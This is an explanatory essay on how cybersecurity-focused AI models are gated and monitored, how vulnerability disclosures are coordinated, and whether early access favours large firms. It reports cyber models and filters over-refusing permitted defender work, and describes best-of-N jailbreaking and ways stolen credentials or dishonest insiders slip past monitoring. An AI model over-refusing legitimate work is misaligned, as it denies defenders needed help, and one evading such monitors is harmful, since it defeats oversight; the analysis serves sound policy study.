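Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in her company's login page and wants OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to write an exploit for it, because her manager won't pay for a repair without proof. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI was limiting the model to a small number of approved customers because it feared misuse. Her request has to pass several controls, each guarding against a different kind of misuse.

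### From application to answer

The company first applies through someone authorised to sign for it, who describes the intended work and completes a short check of identity documents and basic business information. This makes fake applicants rarer and gives OpenAI somebody to hold responsible. The check can't be used to predict what an engineer at the company will do a year later, and OpenAI says it does not expect such measures to prevent all misuse.

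Once a company is approved, an owner still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and a user of OpenAI's Codex app has to switch it on again when making a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that a program's request comes from an approved internet address. A stolen API key should therefore produce an error when used from any other address, but an attacker who controls a computer inside the company's network could still get through.

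Anthropic bans API keys in its two upper tiers. In Defense Access, keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic will ban them there too. It recommends short-lived tokens instead, which a program obtains by proving its identity to the company's own login provider. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, these tokens limit the damage from a leaked credential but do not guarantee security on their own. Someone who took over the login provider could presumably request new tokens.

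Individual Daybreak users need a hardware security key. The key signs a one-off challenge tied to the real site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing that a thief can reuse. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret cannot be copied off the device, and it verifies the model when the user registers the key. A user who later removes the key can lose access and must then verify their identity again. Without this rule, someone could register a key to get access, then remove it and keep using a less secure account.

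When the engineer then sends a request, a filter outside the model may block it or send it to a different model, or the model itself may refuse. Approval makes filtering and refusals less common but doesn't eliminate them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and researchers complained about its refusals. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses far fewer requests.

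One of OpenAI's published examples shows how little evidence of intent a filter has at this level. The prompt was a request for a tool that gets past the Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol refused. A professional tester might need such a tool to show what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop. But cookies can contain the session tokens that account thieves sell, so a criminal would want the same code. When the model complies, OpenAI relies mostly on having approved the right person.

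Filters also block legitimate work. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates, and Anthropic warns that filters may still block permitted work by approved users. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later it released Fable 5 with an imprecise filter that blocked dual-use cyber work in general.

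Models such as GPT-6 Cyber can also take actions, such as running an exploit they have written. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI also encourages Codex users to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before they run. These measures should help when a model oversteps an honest user's instructions, but they are less useful against a dishonest user, who can say that a stranger's server is in scope.

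After the model answers, the provider may store the exchange, check it for signs of misuse and end the customer's access, but the engineer would still have the exploit.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

The company also had to accept the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which adds six clauses to OpenAI's ordinary services contract. The addendum is named after Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme that became Daybreak.

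The opening clause requires the customer to answer the application form truthfully and to report any material change, such as new owners or a new line of business. A false or outdated answer is a material breach, so OpenAI doesn't have to prove that a customer attacked anyone before acting against it. This should deter an established company that wants to keep its access, but a front company set up to get one good exploit has much less to lose.

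Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised work. The attached Cyber Abuse Policy forbids, among other things, stealing credentials, taking data, disrupting services and helping sanctioned organisations. It allows authorised tests and malware analysis as long as the work does not "enable real-world harm" or give abusers practical help. The engineer's work is within these rules because her company owns the login page. It is less clear whether the rules allow the work of a researcher who plans to publish an exploit, since almost any working exploit would help an abuser who read it.

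The clause on credentials covers the customer's account, API keys and approved users, none of which the customer may share with outsiders. It also may not share or sell access to the model's capabilities without OpenAI's written consent, so it cannot run outsiders' requests for a fee even if it keeps its password secret. The customer is responsible for everything done with its credentials, so it has good reason to guard them.

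The company must also tell OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised use, including by its own employees. This may be the most useful duty in the contract, because an employer can notice things that OpenAI can't, such as an engineer copying exploits to a portable drive. But the other clauses discourage reporting. A company that reports unauthorised use risks losing its access and paying for the damage, which gives it a reason not to look too closely.

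The addendum lets OpenAI take any action it thinks necessary, "in its sole discretion", including suspending access without a refund or demanding more documents. OpenAI can therefore cut off a suspect before it finishes investigating, which matters when an intruder may be using the account. But the addendum doesn't require OpenAI to give notice or reasons, or to offer an appeal, so a mistaken suspension could leave an honest security team without its tools during an attack.

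The last clause is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If somebody breaches the addendum by using the company's credentials to break into a hospital, and the hospital sues OpenAI, the company must cover what OpenAI owes the hospital, plus legal fees. The usual limit on the company's liability does not apply. The clause covers "any use" of the credentials in breach of the terms, so it might apply even if a thief used them.

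OpenAI's unlimited liability clause should make a large bank careful, but a small firm could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a serious attack. The clause might also discourage careful small firms from applying. It compensates OpenAI but does not repair a hospital's systems after an attack. Government bodies are exempt where the law prevents them from agreeing to it.

Government users accept additional terms that forbid offensive operations and limit their work to an approved government mission. Contractors may use the access only to support that mission. These terms are clear, but like the restrictions in spyware contracts, they depend on someone finding out what the customer does.

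Anthropic's published rules are similar to OpenAI's in many ways. They forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier, as well as any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic says it can withdraw access at its sole discretion "if we see activity that violates our policies", which is slightly narrower than OpenAI's right to act whenever it thinks action is necessary. A firm that wants to serve clients must give the name and title of the company officer who approves the arrangement. The rules on Anthropic's help page contain no indemnity and no duty to report suspected misuse, though applicants also accept separate programme terms that may include them.

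Contractual secrecy can also do harm, because smaller banks outside Glasswing depend on partners such as JPMorganChase to tell them about flaws in software they all use. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic freed Glasswing partners to share Mythos's findings with regulators and industry peers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

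### Findings without the model

A provider can also withhold direct access to the model, as Anthropic does with its code scanner, Claude Security. For each flaw that Mythos 5 finds, the user gets only a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested patch, which a person must approve.

Someone who steals a Claude Security login therefore can't have Mythos write ransomware or attack a live network. The login is also worth less to a reseller, whose customers would get only a code scanner. Anthropic evidently considers this kind of access safer, because it accepts applications from companies that want to build similar defensive products, in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but not yet from those whose products would let customers prompt the model.

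The restriction excludes a lot of legitimate work. The engineer would get a severity rating and a patch, but not the demonstration her manager wants. She also could not use the scanner to test a running network, take apart malware or investigate a break-in as it happens.

Checking the results can also be harder than getting them. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes Nikos Baxevanis, an engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, on an AI-assisted scan for bugs in the foundation's software. He was surprised by "how little of the work went into finding them", compared with separating real bugs from those that only looked real. A good way to check a suspected bug is to ask the model to try to exploit it. Users with direct access can do this, but Claude Security users have to check the bug some other way.

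Limiting the output also doesn't stop findings from leaking, because the product delivers a list of unpatched flaws, which a dishonest employee could sell. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but its announcement doesn't explain how it would stop someone copying an open-source project into their own repository and scanning it. The scan would then list flaws in software that other people rely on.

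The policy researchers who proposed differential access also suggested training a smaller model to copy only the large model's defensive skills, so that anyone who got past the interface would reach a less dangerous model. They cautioned that nobody had yet shown such a model could be both safely limited and useful.

### Who can read the logs?

A provider that judges each request separately will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it therefore began keeping business customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had agreements not to store them. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Anthropic can keep exchanges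 flagged by its systems for up to two years.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. These restrictions are a sensible precaution against the provider's insiders, who could otherwise browse customers' secrets.

Many customers still objected. CX Today wrote that Microsoft had reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new rule. Security teams have particular reason to worry because their conversations may contain source code, unpatched flaws and working exploits. Many flaws stay unpatched for months, so a 30-day archive will usually contain some that attackers can still use, and anyone who stole it could get them from many companies at once.

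But keeping no records is also risky. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cited "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, some of which involved stolen business credentials and was hard to detect without monitoring. Anthropic gave no figures, so this is evidence that the problem exists, but not of how much the logs help.

OpenAI offered customers an alternative in August, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that OpenAI doesn't have. OpenAI learns only the type and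 severity of a suspected problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced the system.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced the following month, also keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send alerts directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic designed the safeguards with more than 100 customers, many in industries with strict rules about who may see client data.

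This should work well against an outside thief, because the company wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It works much less well if the company itself is dishonest, or if the person reading the alerts is the culprit. Trenchant, for example, put Williams in charge of investigating his own thefts. OpenAI's system at least gives OpenAI a signal, so it can suspend the account. But if the customer says the work was authorised and doesn't share the conversation, OpenAI must either accept the explanation or act without seeing what was said.

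For now, Anthropic also has a gap in its monitoring. At the start of December, it had not made its new system generally available. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable without data retention. The exemption also covers their internal work with Mythos. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but it has no stored conversations to search for the slower patterns that led it to require retention. OpenAI is stricter and requires organisations to set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber through its API without data retention.

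The policy researchers predicted that developers would be tempted to compete by monitoring less, since customers like privacy. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI promoted zero retention two months after Anthropic restricted it, and Anthropic then offered exemptions. But both companies developed new ways to monitor without reading everything, which they might not have done if customers had accepted the original restriction.

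### Most alerts are false

Even a good monitoring system will mostly flag honest people if abusers are rare. Suppose a programme has 10,000 users, ten of whom are abusing it, and the system detects 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It would flag nine abusers and about 100 honest users. These numbers are invented, as neither company appears to have published such rates for its vetted users.

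The system catches nine of the ten abusers. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 honest users, or about 100 people. The share of alerts that are correct is

*abusers flagged ÷ (abusers flagged + honest users flagged) = 9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%.*

If the provider suspended everyone it flagged, it would cut off about eleven honest defenders for each abuser and would still miss one abuser. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

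| Assumption changed | Abusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Detects every abuser | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| One abuser instead of ten | 0.9 on average | 100 | 1% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last abuser. If identity checks keep out nine of the ten abusers, the programme is safer, but about 99 of every 100 alerts are false (bottom row). Reviewers may then stop taking alerts seriously.

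A second check by a human reviewer can help. If the reviewer is as accurate as the software and makes unrelated mistakes, they will confirm about eight of the nine abusers and wrongly confirm only one of the 100 honest users. But their mistakes will probably be related. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's checks to those of banks, which establish what is normal for a customer in order to spot what isn't. Attacking systems is normal for a professional hacker, however, so software and a human reading the same conversation may both mistake an authorised test for a crime.

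To resolve an alert, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as written permission from the system's owner. The customer's security team can usually find this in minutes, while the provider has to ask for it. Customers are therefore often better placed to investigate, but they also have more reason to excuse what they find.

### Who should do the vetting?

Providers also have conflicts of interest because they earn money from the customers they approve and compete with some applicants. Policy researchers have proposed an independent vetting body to avoid these conflicts. It could, for example, accredit individuals as qualified security experts.

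Anthropic decides who gets access, but it already relies partly on outside bodies to vet applicants. A testing firm can prove its competence with an accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testers, or CHECK, the British government's scheme for firms that test public-sector systems. Full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, also counts.

If a separate body decided which applicants to accredit, a rival security company would not have to describe its plans to Anthropic or OpenAI. One accreditation could cover both companies' programmes, and rejected applicants would have somewhere to appeal. The body's funding would need care, though, because if it depended on applicants' fees, it would have a reason to approve them, and if the AI companies paid for it, they could influence its decisions.

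Better vetting would also do little about insiders like Williams. To catch abuse after access is granted, an independent body would have to review a sample of alerts and suspensions, including alerts that customers' own staff had dismissed. Where customers hold the records, the body would need their permission to see them, and the provider could make granting it a condition of access. Neither company appears to have set up such a body for its cyber programme, so the case for one is based on reasoning rather than results.

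### What each control can stop

In the table, "evidence" means somebody has reported a test or a real case, and "reasoning" means the argument for the control rests on its design.

| Control | Stolen credentials | Insider abuse | Resale | Leaked findings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | No help once an account exists | Weak against people with good records | Makes fake accounts harder to create | No help | Evidence of weakness: trusted professionals turned to crime. Otherwise reasoning |
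| Hardware key or short-lived token | Strong at login, weaker if a thief hijacks a session | No help | Makes a login harder to pass on | No help | Reasoning |
| Named users and approved addresses | Blocks many outsiders | No help | Blocks some buyers | No help | Reasoning |
| Filters and refusals | Limit what a thief can do | Weak in permissive tiers | Make access less valuable | No help | Evidence: OpenAI's own refusal tests |
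| Logging and review | Can reveal unusual use | Miss what happens outside the model | Can reveal many people on one account | Create another store to steal | Anthropic reports cases of stolen credentials but no detection rates. Otherwise reasoning |
| Output-only access | Thief cannot request exploits | Insider can still take the findings | Leaves less to sell | No help | Reasoning |
| Contract | Gives the customer a reason to guard accounts | Deters employers more than employees | Deters firms with money to lose | Cannot recover them | Evidence by analogy: spyware customers broke similar terms |
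| Revocation | Stops further use | Stops further use | Stops further use | Cannot recover them | Mixed evidence: Anthropic shut out Cathedral's researchers within a day, but outsiders kept using Mythos Preview for two weeks in April |

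## Who is told first about a flaw, and what did Meltdown and Spectre show?

Nobody can recover a leaked finding, so whoever learns of an unpatched flaw has to decide carefully whom to tell, in what order, and how long before the public. In 2017 the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm faced that decision over Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of the processors in most of the world's computers.

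### How the flaws worked

A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces stay in its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Suppose an attacker's program makes the processor read a secret byte during a wrong guess and load one of 256 places in memory, chosen by the byte's value. The processor discards the byte, but the chosen place now loads faster than the other 255. By timing all 256, the attacker learns the byte and can repeat the process for the next one.

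Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the US Senate that attackers could use the flaws to read passwords and encryption keys. Users of shared cloud computers were at particular risk because a stranger's program might be running on the same machine. Updates could block some of the attacks, but fully removing most of the flaws required new chips. Manion led vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988. The chipmakers had not involved CERT/CC before the flaws became public.

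### Who knew, and when

Much of what we know about the embargo comes from engineers at Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, who described it at a security conference in 2018. Most of these dates come from their account, as reported in TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Researchers, including Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, report the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm |
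| Mid-July | Google's own incident-response team learns of them |
| Late October | Microsoft tells the others that it has made an attack work through a web browser |
| Early November | Chipmakers, researchers and a few software firms meet in person |
| Late November | Red Hat, a leading Linux company, gets official notice |
| 3 January 2018 | Press reports force Intel to respond in public |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned disclosure date |

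Google's late start was an accident. The researchers had told the chipmakers that the rest of Google did not know, but the chipmakers assumed Horn had passed the news on. Red Hat waited almost six months to be told, and its representative, Christopher Robinson, then had to argue for including other Linux companies that were helping to write the fixes.

The large cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google knew about Meltdown and Spectre before the public did. Smaller ones such as DigitalOcean did not, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Spectre & Meltdown highlight tech industry's disparities*, which relayed complaints from a Linux conference that early notice had depended on how many chips a company bought. The biggest buyers also had the most customers to protect, which may explain why they were told first, but small providers were running the same chips.

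IT Pro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reports that Intel did not tell US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, about the flaws until 3 January, by which time they were public. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that Intel had told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government. Intel had an ordinary reason to warn both companies, because they had products to patch. Warning them first also meant that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws before the US government, though no public evidence shows that it did.

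The secret came out partly through the repair work. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders could see them rushing through an unusual change to how the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. Telling fewer people about the flaws in advance would not have hidden that change. Manion noted that public information about the flaws had begun to appear in November.

### Surprise and bad patches

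CERT/CC had no time to prepare its public advice. Its first notice told people to replace their processors, but it soon changed the advice to installing updates. The first advice was technically defensible, but almost nobody could follow it because replacement chips without the flaws did not yet exist. CERT/CC now explains in its disclosure guide that early notice lets coordinators prepare accurate instructions and publish them at the same time as the patches.

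Several of the excluded cloud companies pooled what they could learn about the flaws and the available fixes. This was sensible, but they were doing it during an emergency, after their largest competitors had been able to do the same work in private.

Even the firms with months of notice shipped bad patches. Intel's processor updates made some machines unstable, and Windows updates stopped some AMD computers from starting. Microsoft's initial fix for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user read the system's protected memory and take complete control. Manion attributed such problems to the flaws' complexity and, in some cases, to a lack of lead time. Either a longer embargo or earlier notice to Red Hat might have left more time for testing.

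### How small should the circle be?

Intel told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a letter that it had followed accepted principles of responsible disclosure, which meant fixing the flaws quickly and keeping exploitable details from leaking until the fixes were ready. It said it saw no need to tell American officials because no hackers had exploited the flaws. That reason is weak, because officials can do more with a warning before an attack than after one, and the absence of known attacks doesn't prove that there were none.

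The case for secrecy itself is better. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, said that each added person makes a leak more likely, and that he was shocked the secret had lasted so long with thousands of people working on it. Publishing before a fix exists also reveals the flaw to every attacker, including those too unskilled to find it themselves. A commenter in LWN's *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018) argued that if a flaw has gone unnoticed for many years, attackers are unlikely to discover it during a comparatively short embargo. Researchers had discussed the underlying problem as early as 1995, so half a year was short by comparison. But more than one team had found the processor flaws by 2017, which suggests that the chance of rediscovery was rising.

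In his July 2018 Senate testimony, Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had worried too much about leaks. He proposed telling people in the order they could help. The makers of the faulty part would come first, followed by the companies that build products on it. In rare cases, large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and industry warning bodies such as ISACs should also hear about a flaw before the public does.

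The more people are told about a flaw, the shorter the embargo should be. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Secrecy* recommends shortening an embargo as the more reliable way to reduce the risk of a leak, because the risk grows with time however few people know. Under the formula for leaks among many users, if each person has the same small chance of leaking each month, 2,000 people keeping a secret for three months are as likely to leak it as 1,000 people keeping it for six.

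Engineers may need the six months, but some of that time was wasted in this case. Google's response team lost 45 days to a misunderstanding, and work on browser fixes began only in late October. Telling the right people at the start might have made a shorter embargo possible. Manion's experience also gave some evidence against Doerr's worry. CERT/CC usually tells more people than the chipmakers did, yet he knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had notified in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.

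Manion wanted vendors to warn the US government, and possibly others, sooner. He acknowledged that this raised the question of which governments to trust, since a government may also be a customer or a regulator. Microsoft had a programme that gave approved governments five days' notice of a disclosure, but under it officials would have heard about Meltdown on 4 January, the day after the story broke.

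### Reforms after Meltdown

Linux developers objected to the secrecy terms as well as the delay. Hardware companies wanted them to sign non-disclosure agreements. One LWN commenter thought this was a poor way to ask for help, because it exposed people to legal liability for fixing somebody else's mistake.

In 2019 the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system, published a process for handling embargoed hardware flaws. A company reports the flaw to a small dedicated team through an encrypted mailing list. The developers work under a memorandum of understanding rather than a non-disclosure agreement. The company is supposed to list everyone else it has told or should tell, and the team can suggest other experts needed for the repair. These steps would have caught the confusion over Google and might have brought in the other Linux companies much earlier. The process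 still relies on the hardware maker to make first contact.

In June 2017, the month the chipmakers learned of the flaws, the incident-response association FIRST published guidelines for disclosures that involve many companies. FIRST revised them in 2020, and people often count them among the reforms, but the original version already advised companies to prepare for an early leak and to use a coordinator where appropriate. The Meltdown embargo therefore went wrong partly because companies did not apply existing advice.

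Personal contact seems to have helped as much as any document. Doerr called the November meeting a turning point, and Robinson said in 2018 that the companies were working together much better on new variants of the flaws.

### The new clearinghouses

The chipmakers had to coordinate the response to a handful of related flaws, while AI models now find thousands of unrelated ones, often in software that volunteers maintain. In mid-2026 the US government and two industry groups set up clearinghouses to check reports of these flaws, remove duplicates and get the flaws fixed.

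Gold Eagle is the government's version. The White House (2026) put the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War in charge of it. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Gold Eagle platform gathers AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE, a website where CERT/CC coordinates disclosures with software makers. CERT/CC, which learned about Meltdown from the news, is now among the first to be told. CISA also plans to send checked findings to system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure, as the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

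The government has said little about who learns of a flaw first. It did not name the participating companies when Gold Eagle launched in July, and by the end of the month it had not published rules for joining, keeping reports confidential or choosing priorities. The order that created Gold Eagle required the Treasury to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which could use unpatched flaws for espionage. The White House announcement did not limit which agencies could read about an unpatched flaw.

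Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that collecting so many unpatched flaws in one place would attract thieves. She also thought CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Such delays would make theft more damaging, because a slow clearinghouse holds more unpatched flaws at any one time. Gold Eagle can still be useful if it concentrates on flaws that need national coordination and leaves the rest to software makers.

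The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. A shared response team checks each report and prepares a patch. Its director, Francis Perron, wrote in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) that the team would normally have a patch ready before any disclosure, but would try to involve a project's maintainers early in developing it. Linux distributors, which package the software for users, join at the end to test the fix. If a critical project has no active maintainer, Akrites promises to maintain it.

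Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* reports that each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers. Robinson, the Red Hat representative who had to wait until November 2017, is Akrites' chief technology officer and chose VINCE as the basis for its platform.

Athena has the most unusual order. The security company Chainguard runs it for a coalition that includes Cisco, JPMorganChase and Morgan Stanley. Members submit flaws, and Chainguard builds repaired versions of the affected software. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* promises members access to these versions for 30 days before disclosure. Security companies get details of the flaws so they can block attacks on their customers' networks. Athena passes the fix to Akrites only after this, and Akrites takes it to the maintainers.

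| Clearinghouse | Hears first | Hears next | Hears last before the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | The government's platform, then CERT/CC for selected flaws | Software makers, operators and agencies | Order not published |
| Akrites | Its response team | The project's maintainers | Linux distributors |
| Athena | Chainguard | Members and security partners | Akrites, then the maintainers |

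Under Manion's approach, the people who can repair the original software are told first. Athena tells them near the end, so a bank can be running a repaired library while the library's maintainer doesn't know it is broken. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* defends this order by arguing that many maintainers are unreachable or exhausted, and that even good coordination might reach only half of all projects. It also argues, much as OpenAI does, that security companies can protect those who patch slowly, such as a hospital with one IT worker.

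This is a fair argument for involving the security companies early, and Chainguard tries to limit what they learn. Each partner describes the attacks it can block and how much notice it needs. A person at Chainguard checks the description, and a filter sends the partner only the flaws that match it. Microsoft's early-warning programme had a similar purpose and still had at least one proven leak.

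The argument is weaker for the 30 days of private fixes. Each repaired library contains a clue to the flaw, as a published fix does, and everyone outside Athena still has the flaw during those 30 days. The wait may also be longer than planned. At Athena's launch in June, Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026) quoted Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, as expecting the first coordinated disclosures in about a month. Chainguard announced the start of those disclosures on 28 September.

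When Akrites launched, LWN co-founder Jonathan Corbet argued that a flaw an AI model can find is not a secret, and that treating it as one may only slow the fix. A commenter replying to his post predicted that the easily found flaws would soon run out and that access to a good model would then not be enough. Robinson estimated that 30% of Akrites' early reports were duplicates, which gives Corbet's argument some support. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with a similar model probably will too. The duplicates may also mean that everyone began with the same popular projects, in which case flaws in less-studied software could stay secret for longer.

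An embargo on an AI-found flaw should therefore be short unless finding it took unusual skill or a model that few people have. The rule of thumb that a bug hidden for twenty years will probably stay hidden for another six months no longer works once a new model can search the same code in an afternoon.

### The cryptography secret of December 2026

A weakness in cryptography is harder to handle because there may be nothing to patch. If the mathematics behind an algorithm is weak, every program that relies on it has to switch to another algorithm, which can take years.

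On 2 December 2026, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, described the two notices as contradictory. Both notices could be true if the danger is serious but not yet practical for most attackers, though readers had no way to tell whether this was the case.

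Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement confirming that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

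The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to spend several more years moving their own systems to such algorithms, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. This expensive change of plan is better evidence than a press release that they take the findings seriously.

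Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirming that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't name the algorithms either, and said questions about the secrecy were for the NSA.

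The case for withholding the method is strong. Nobody can replace the affected cryptography quickly, so publication would let attackers use the method long before most defenders could respond. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker could also use it on messages recorded years ago, and no later upgrade would protect those. The public already has the most useful advice, which is to move to the post-quantum standards. Telling the government early also avoided Intel's mistake of not doing so with Meltdown and Spectre.

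Anthropic has been more open when the danger was smaller. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, but that subtler results like the one on AES needed experts to check them. Independent cryptographers can't check results they can't see, so for now they have to rely on the companies and governments that have examined them.

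Secrecy causes other problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The Rupture Brief objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. The NSA could also use the findings to spy on other countries, and those countries may not know which algorithms to replace.

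The secret may not last, either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones. In their statement, they warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

Withholding the names of the algorithms is therefore harder to justify than withholding the method. If the names were published, attackers would know where to point their own models, which could save them a lot of searching, but defenders would also know what to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI know which of their systems are most exposed and can start with those. Without the names, a hospital that can afford to replace only a third of its systems next year has to guess which ones to choose.

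## Does early access entrench large firms?

Early access to a model, like early knowledge of a flaw, can give recipients an advantage over their competitors, and Glasswing's first recipients included some of the world's largest companies.

That advantage could strengthen large firms in three ways. A partner can secure its own products before its rivals can. A security vendor can build a better product on a model that other vendors lack. The AI developer gains power over a market in which it also sells, because it decides which competitors may use its best model. The analysis firm ABI Research thought it practical to start with the largest firms, which can deal with the most damaging threats, but warned that doing so would widen existing differences in market power.

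### Securing a product before rivals can

In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, Madhavi Singh gives the example of Google, which could use Mythos Preview to fix flaws in products such as its browser while excluded competitors could not. Once the model became public, those competitors might be more vulnerable than Google.

Browsers are a weak example of early access entrenching large firms. Apple and Microsoft were launch partners, Mozilla also had the model, and several smaller browsers use Google's open-source Chromium code and can adopt its fixes. The argument is stronger for products with private code. For example, a small maker of network equipment doesn't benefit from a fix to Cisco's code.

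*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares how many flaws companies published before and after the launch. The twelve launch partners (counting Anthropic) and IBM more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, an increase of about 36 flaws per company per month. But the Chinese firms with the most flaws were router makers such as Tenda, which hardly compete with Apple or JPMorganChase.

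Mosk's comparison with 26 large companies outside China is more relevant to Singh's worry, because the 26 include nine security vendors and five banks. Relative to this group, the partners' disclosures rose by about 40%. The result is statistically weaker and covers only April and May, since some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June. Some may also have been among the 40 or so organisations that had the model from April but that Anthropic did not name, in which case the real effect of access was probably larger.

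More disclosures do not necessarily mean safer products. The number of flaws that attackers exploited in partners' products did not change relative to the 26, though Mosk had too few cases to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Buyers may not notice better security either. A company that publishes only 20 flaws a month because it never searched for the rest can look more careful than one that publishes 60.

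Excluded companies also got unexpected help from outside researchers. Mosk followed 7,237 of them, many of whom earn bounties by reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on Glasswing partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They apparently looked elsewhere because the partners' own teams were now finding the flaws. The effect was small in absolute terms. A typical researcher who specialised in partners' code made about one fewer report every two years, and part of the decline may have started before Glasswing.

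### Building a better security product

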